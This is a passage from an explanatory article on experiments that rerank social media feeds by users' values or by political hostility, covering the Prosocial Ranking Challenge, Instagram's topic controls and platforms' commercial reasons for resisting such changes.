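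Someone guessing would be right half the time, so these rates overstate how often people recognised the feed. If people either recognised the feed or guessed, they recognised it in 52 per cent of trials in the first experiment, but in only 23 per cent when they had moved several sliders in the second. X's feed was a hard comparison, though. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues replaced it with a random shuffle in a smaller test, people who could move all 19 sliders were right 69 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent.

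Recognising a feed isn't the same as liking it, and neither experiment measured which feed people would rather use.

The researchers also compared the order of posts in the two feeds for the 47 people who could move every slider. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.06, so the two feeds put about 53 per cent of pairs of posts in the same order. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. A correlation near zero is weak evidence for this, since ranking posts by length might well produce an order uncorrelated with X's too.

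The content of the feeds is better evidence. X's ranking gave the most prominence to pleasure and novelty. The users' settings increased the prominence of selfless values, such as caring and equality, about three and a half times as much as they did for self-enhancing values, such as wealth and power.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Nobody used those value-ranked feeds for more than one session. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds on X for a week during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers, rather than the users, decided what to promote or demote.

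The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline with no changes. After that, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

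The results below come from the team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). Feelings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
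| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Two points is a small change for any one person, but Americans' feelings towards the other party usually take about three years to change that much. The estimates are imprecise. The first has a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The two experiments pushed feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is reassuring.

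The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the post-experiment survey. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the experiment, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up over time (*Algorithms really do create political polarization*).

The evidence on how much engagement a platform would lose changed between the study's preprint and the published article. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent, likes or reposts. But ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which covers the published article, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged with a slightly higher share of what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes, but neither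 piece gives a figure. A week would be too short to measure the full loss, since the loss in Facebook's 2018 test of an unranked feed was still growing after ten days.

### Five rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was longer and larger. Its organisers invited researchers to propose better rankings, chose three of the entries with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used either one of these five rankings or the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). A browser extension changed their feeds on all three platforms at the same time.

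| Ranking | What it did | Change in hostility between parties (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
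| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties should find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Added articles from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

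Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold only about 1 per cent of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain all three. It could more easily explain any one of them, and the evidence that hostility fell is weaker than the evidence that people rated their own experience lower, which was another of the three.

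That decline was 0.038 standard deviations overall and came mostly from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). So one of the two rankings that most reduced hostility also made people's experience worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been depressing, or that the new posts replaced ones people valued. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down looks like a better option, since it reduced hostility without a significant decline in experience.

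Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one for business. This is plausible for X, whose formula scores the predicted actions on each post rather than the length of the visit. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so some of them may have moved between devices.

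The organisers announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. That claim holds for X but not for Facebook or Reddit. It also conflicts with reports that people spent less time on X in the *Science* experiment, although most of the challenge's rankings added or promoted constructive posts instead of only demoting hostile ones. Northwestern University (2026) describes another study in which a more diverse feed reduced toxic content without making the feed less enjoyable.

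Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reach phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. Publishers' response to Facebook's 2018 change supports the second reason. But writers might also learn to imitate whatever the model scores highly, for example by wrapping an attack on the other party in a touching personal story.

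### Aspirations, errors and the choice of values

The values people choose may be aspirations. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, people set the sliders with their reflective self but may do most of their scrolling with their impulsive self. Someone might turn up "equality", then find the resulting posts dull and stop opening the app. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that 94 per cent of people's slider settings correlated positively with their survey answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. Both measures are self-reported, so this doesn't show what people would enjoy or be glad to have read. The researchers acknowledge that they need a longer study to find out whether people would choose such a feed and keep using it. They also want users to be able to revisit their settings.

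An aspirational feed can be a reasonable choice. Someone trying to drink less may be glad to have no wine in the house, even on an evening when they would have opened a bottle. After people have used their settings for a month, a platform could ask whether they want to keep them.

People's values also don't always match the posts they want to see. Thirteen volunteers thought aloud while using the sliders. One turned up the achievement slider to get posts about AI, and also got a motivational speaker they liked. Another cared about nature but turned that slider down, because they expected people on Twitter to "amplify the worst part of it".

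A feed matched to someone's values, or ranked by users' answers about individual posts, could become an echo chamber. A person who turns up tradition and turns down tolerance may see little from people who disagree. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose limiting how much more or less common users can make a value than it is in other people's feeds, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Either remedy reduces the control that the sliders were meant to give users, because someone else has to set the limits.

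The scoring model also makes errors. On about 4,500 posts that several people had rated, GPT-4o's ratings were 0.95 points away from the average human rating. Individual human raters were 1.07 points away from the average of the others, so the model did slightly better than a typical person. But an error of one point is large on a scale from 0 to 6, and it does most harm when a value is rare. Suppose that 14 of 270 posts express humility and the model rates them all highly, but gives equally high ratings to 5 per cent of the rest. Those are about 13 more posts, so nearly half of the posts at the top of the feed don't belong there.

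Some errors may be systematic. The researchers note that language models tend to reflect Western values, and that there are no objectively correct ratings to use in checking for this bias. They suggest using models that represent more points of view, or classifiers adapted to different groups of users.

Users can adjust sliders only for the values on the list. Schwartz's 19 values don't include accuracy, so a user who mainly wants posts that are true has no slider for that. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose the list because psychologists have tested it widely and because it describes which values conflict. They say other lists could replace it, including ones that communities write for themselves.

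In the *Science* experiment, users had no say in the list, which is partly why its designers reordered posts instead of removing them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that removing posts might raise "censorship concerns". But moving a post far down a feed can have much the same effect if few people scroll that far.

### Topics instead of values

On 10 June 2026 Instagram extended Your Algorithm, a tool that lets users choose the topics that interest them, to its main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). The tool bases the choices on each user's activity in the app, so people are partly editing a list their own behaviour produced. Users still can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later in June Instagram tested more ways to reach the controls,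 but it left out some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson (2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

Topics are easier to understand than values, and several of the volunteers who thought aloud used the value sliders to find topics. But a topic control can't separate a patient explanation of a new gun law from a stream of abuse about it. Someone who wants only the explanation also needs a control over how people write.

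On 4 December, Bell (2026) reported in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that Meta had given only American teenagers a way to opt out of Instagram's recommendations. Meta did so as part of a multibillion-dollar settlement with state attorneys general.

Piccardi (2025), in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media*, calls it a common misconception that people must choose between engagement ranking and a chronological feed. The extensions show that many rankings lie between the two, but also that providing one from outside the platform is awkward. The extension in the *Science* experiment delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first loaded. A platform could avoid most of this delay by rating each post once, at publication, because the ratings don't depend on the reader.

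### Why a platform might decline

When a ranking lowers use, people also see fewer advertisements. If each of a billion users spent 22 fewer seconds a day on a platform, it would lose about six million hours of use every day. Less political hostility mostly benefits society as a whole, and the company can't charge for that benefit. It might also lose users to rivals that kept their old rankings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often let engagement decide what they launch, and expect them to use values alongside engagement rather than in place of it.

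Choosing values openly is also a political risk. A company that ranks by predicted engagement can say it only gives people what they want, but one that promotes tolerance or demotes outrage has to defend how it defines them. Cunningham reported that Facebook's managers told engineers in 2020 to speak only of user preferences, possibly because of this risk. Letting users set the weights reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the company still chooses the list of values and the model that rates the posts.

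A platform might be more willing to change its ranking if it could see that the new one served its users better over the long term. *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that platforms optimise for long-term user value and test their results with long-running holdout groups. A holdout group is a random set of users who don't get the changes everyone else gets.

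Holdout groups can reveal harm that ordinary A/B tests miss because the effect of each change is so small. If a platform makes 50 changes in a year and each lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, engineers would need about 157,000 survey answers from each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of any single change. By the end of the year, the total loss would be half a standard deviation, and 63 answers from each group would give the same chance of detecting it.

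The holdout wouldn't show which of the 50 changes to reverse. Like any control group, it would also miss harm that reaches everyone. Its members would go without any changes that protected users, as happened at TikTok. Engineers could give everyone the safety fixes, but then the comparison would no longer measure the fixes' effect.
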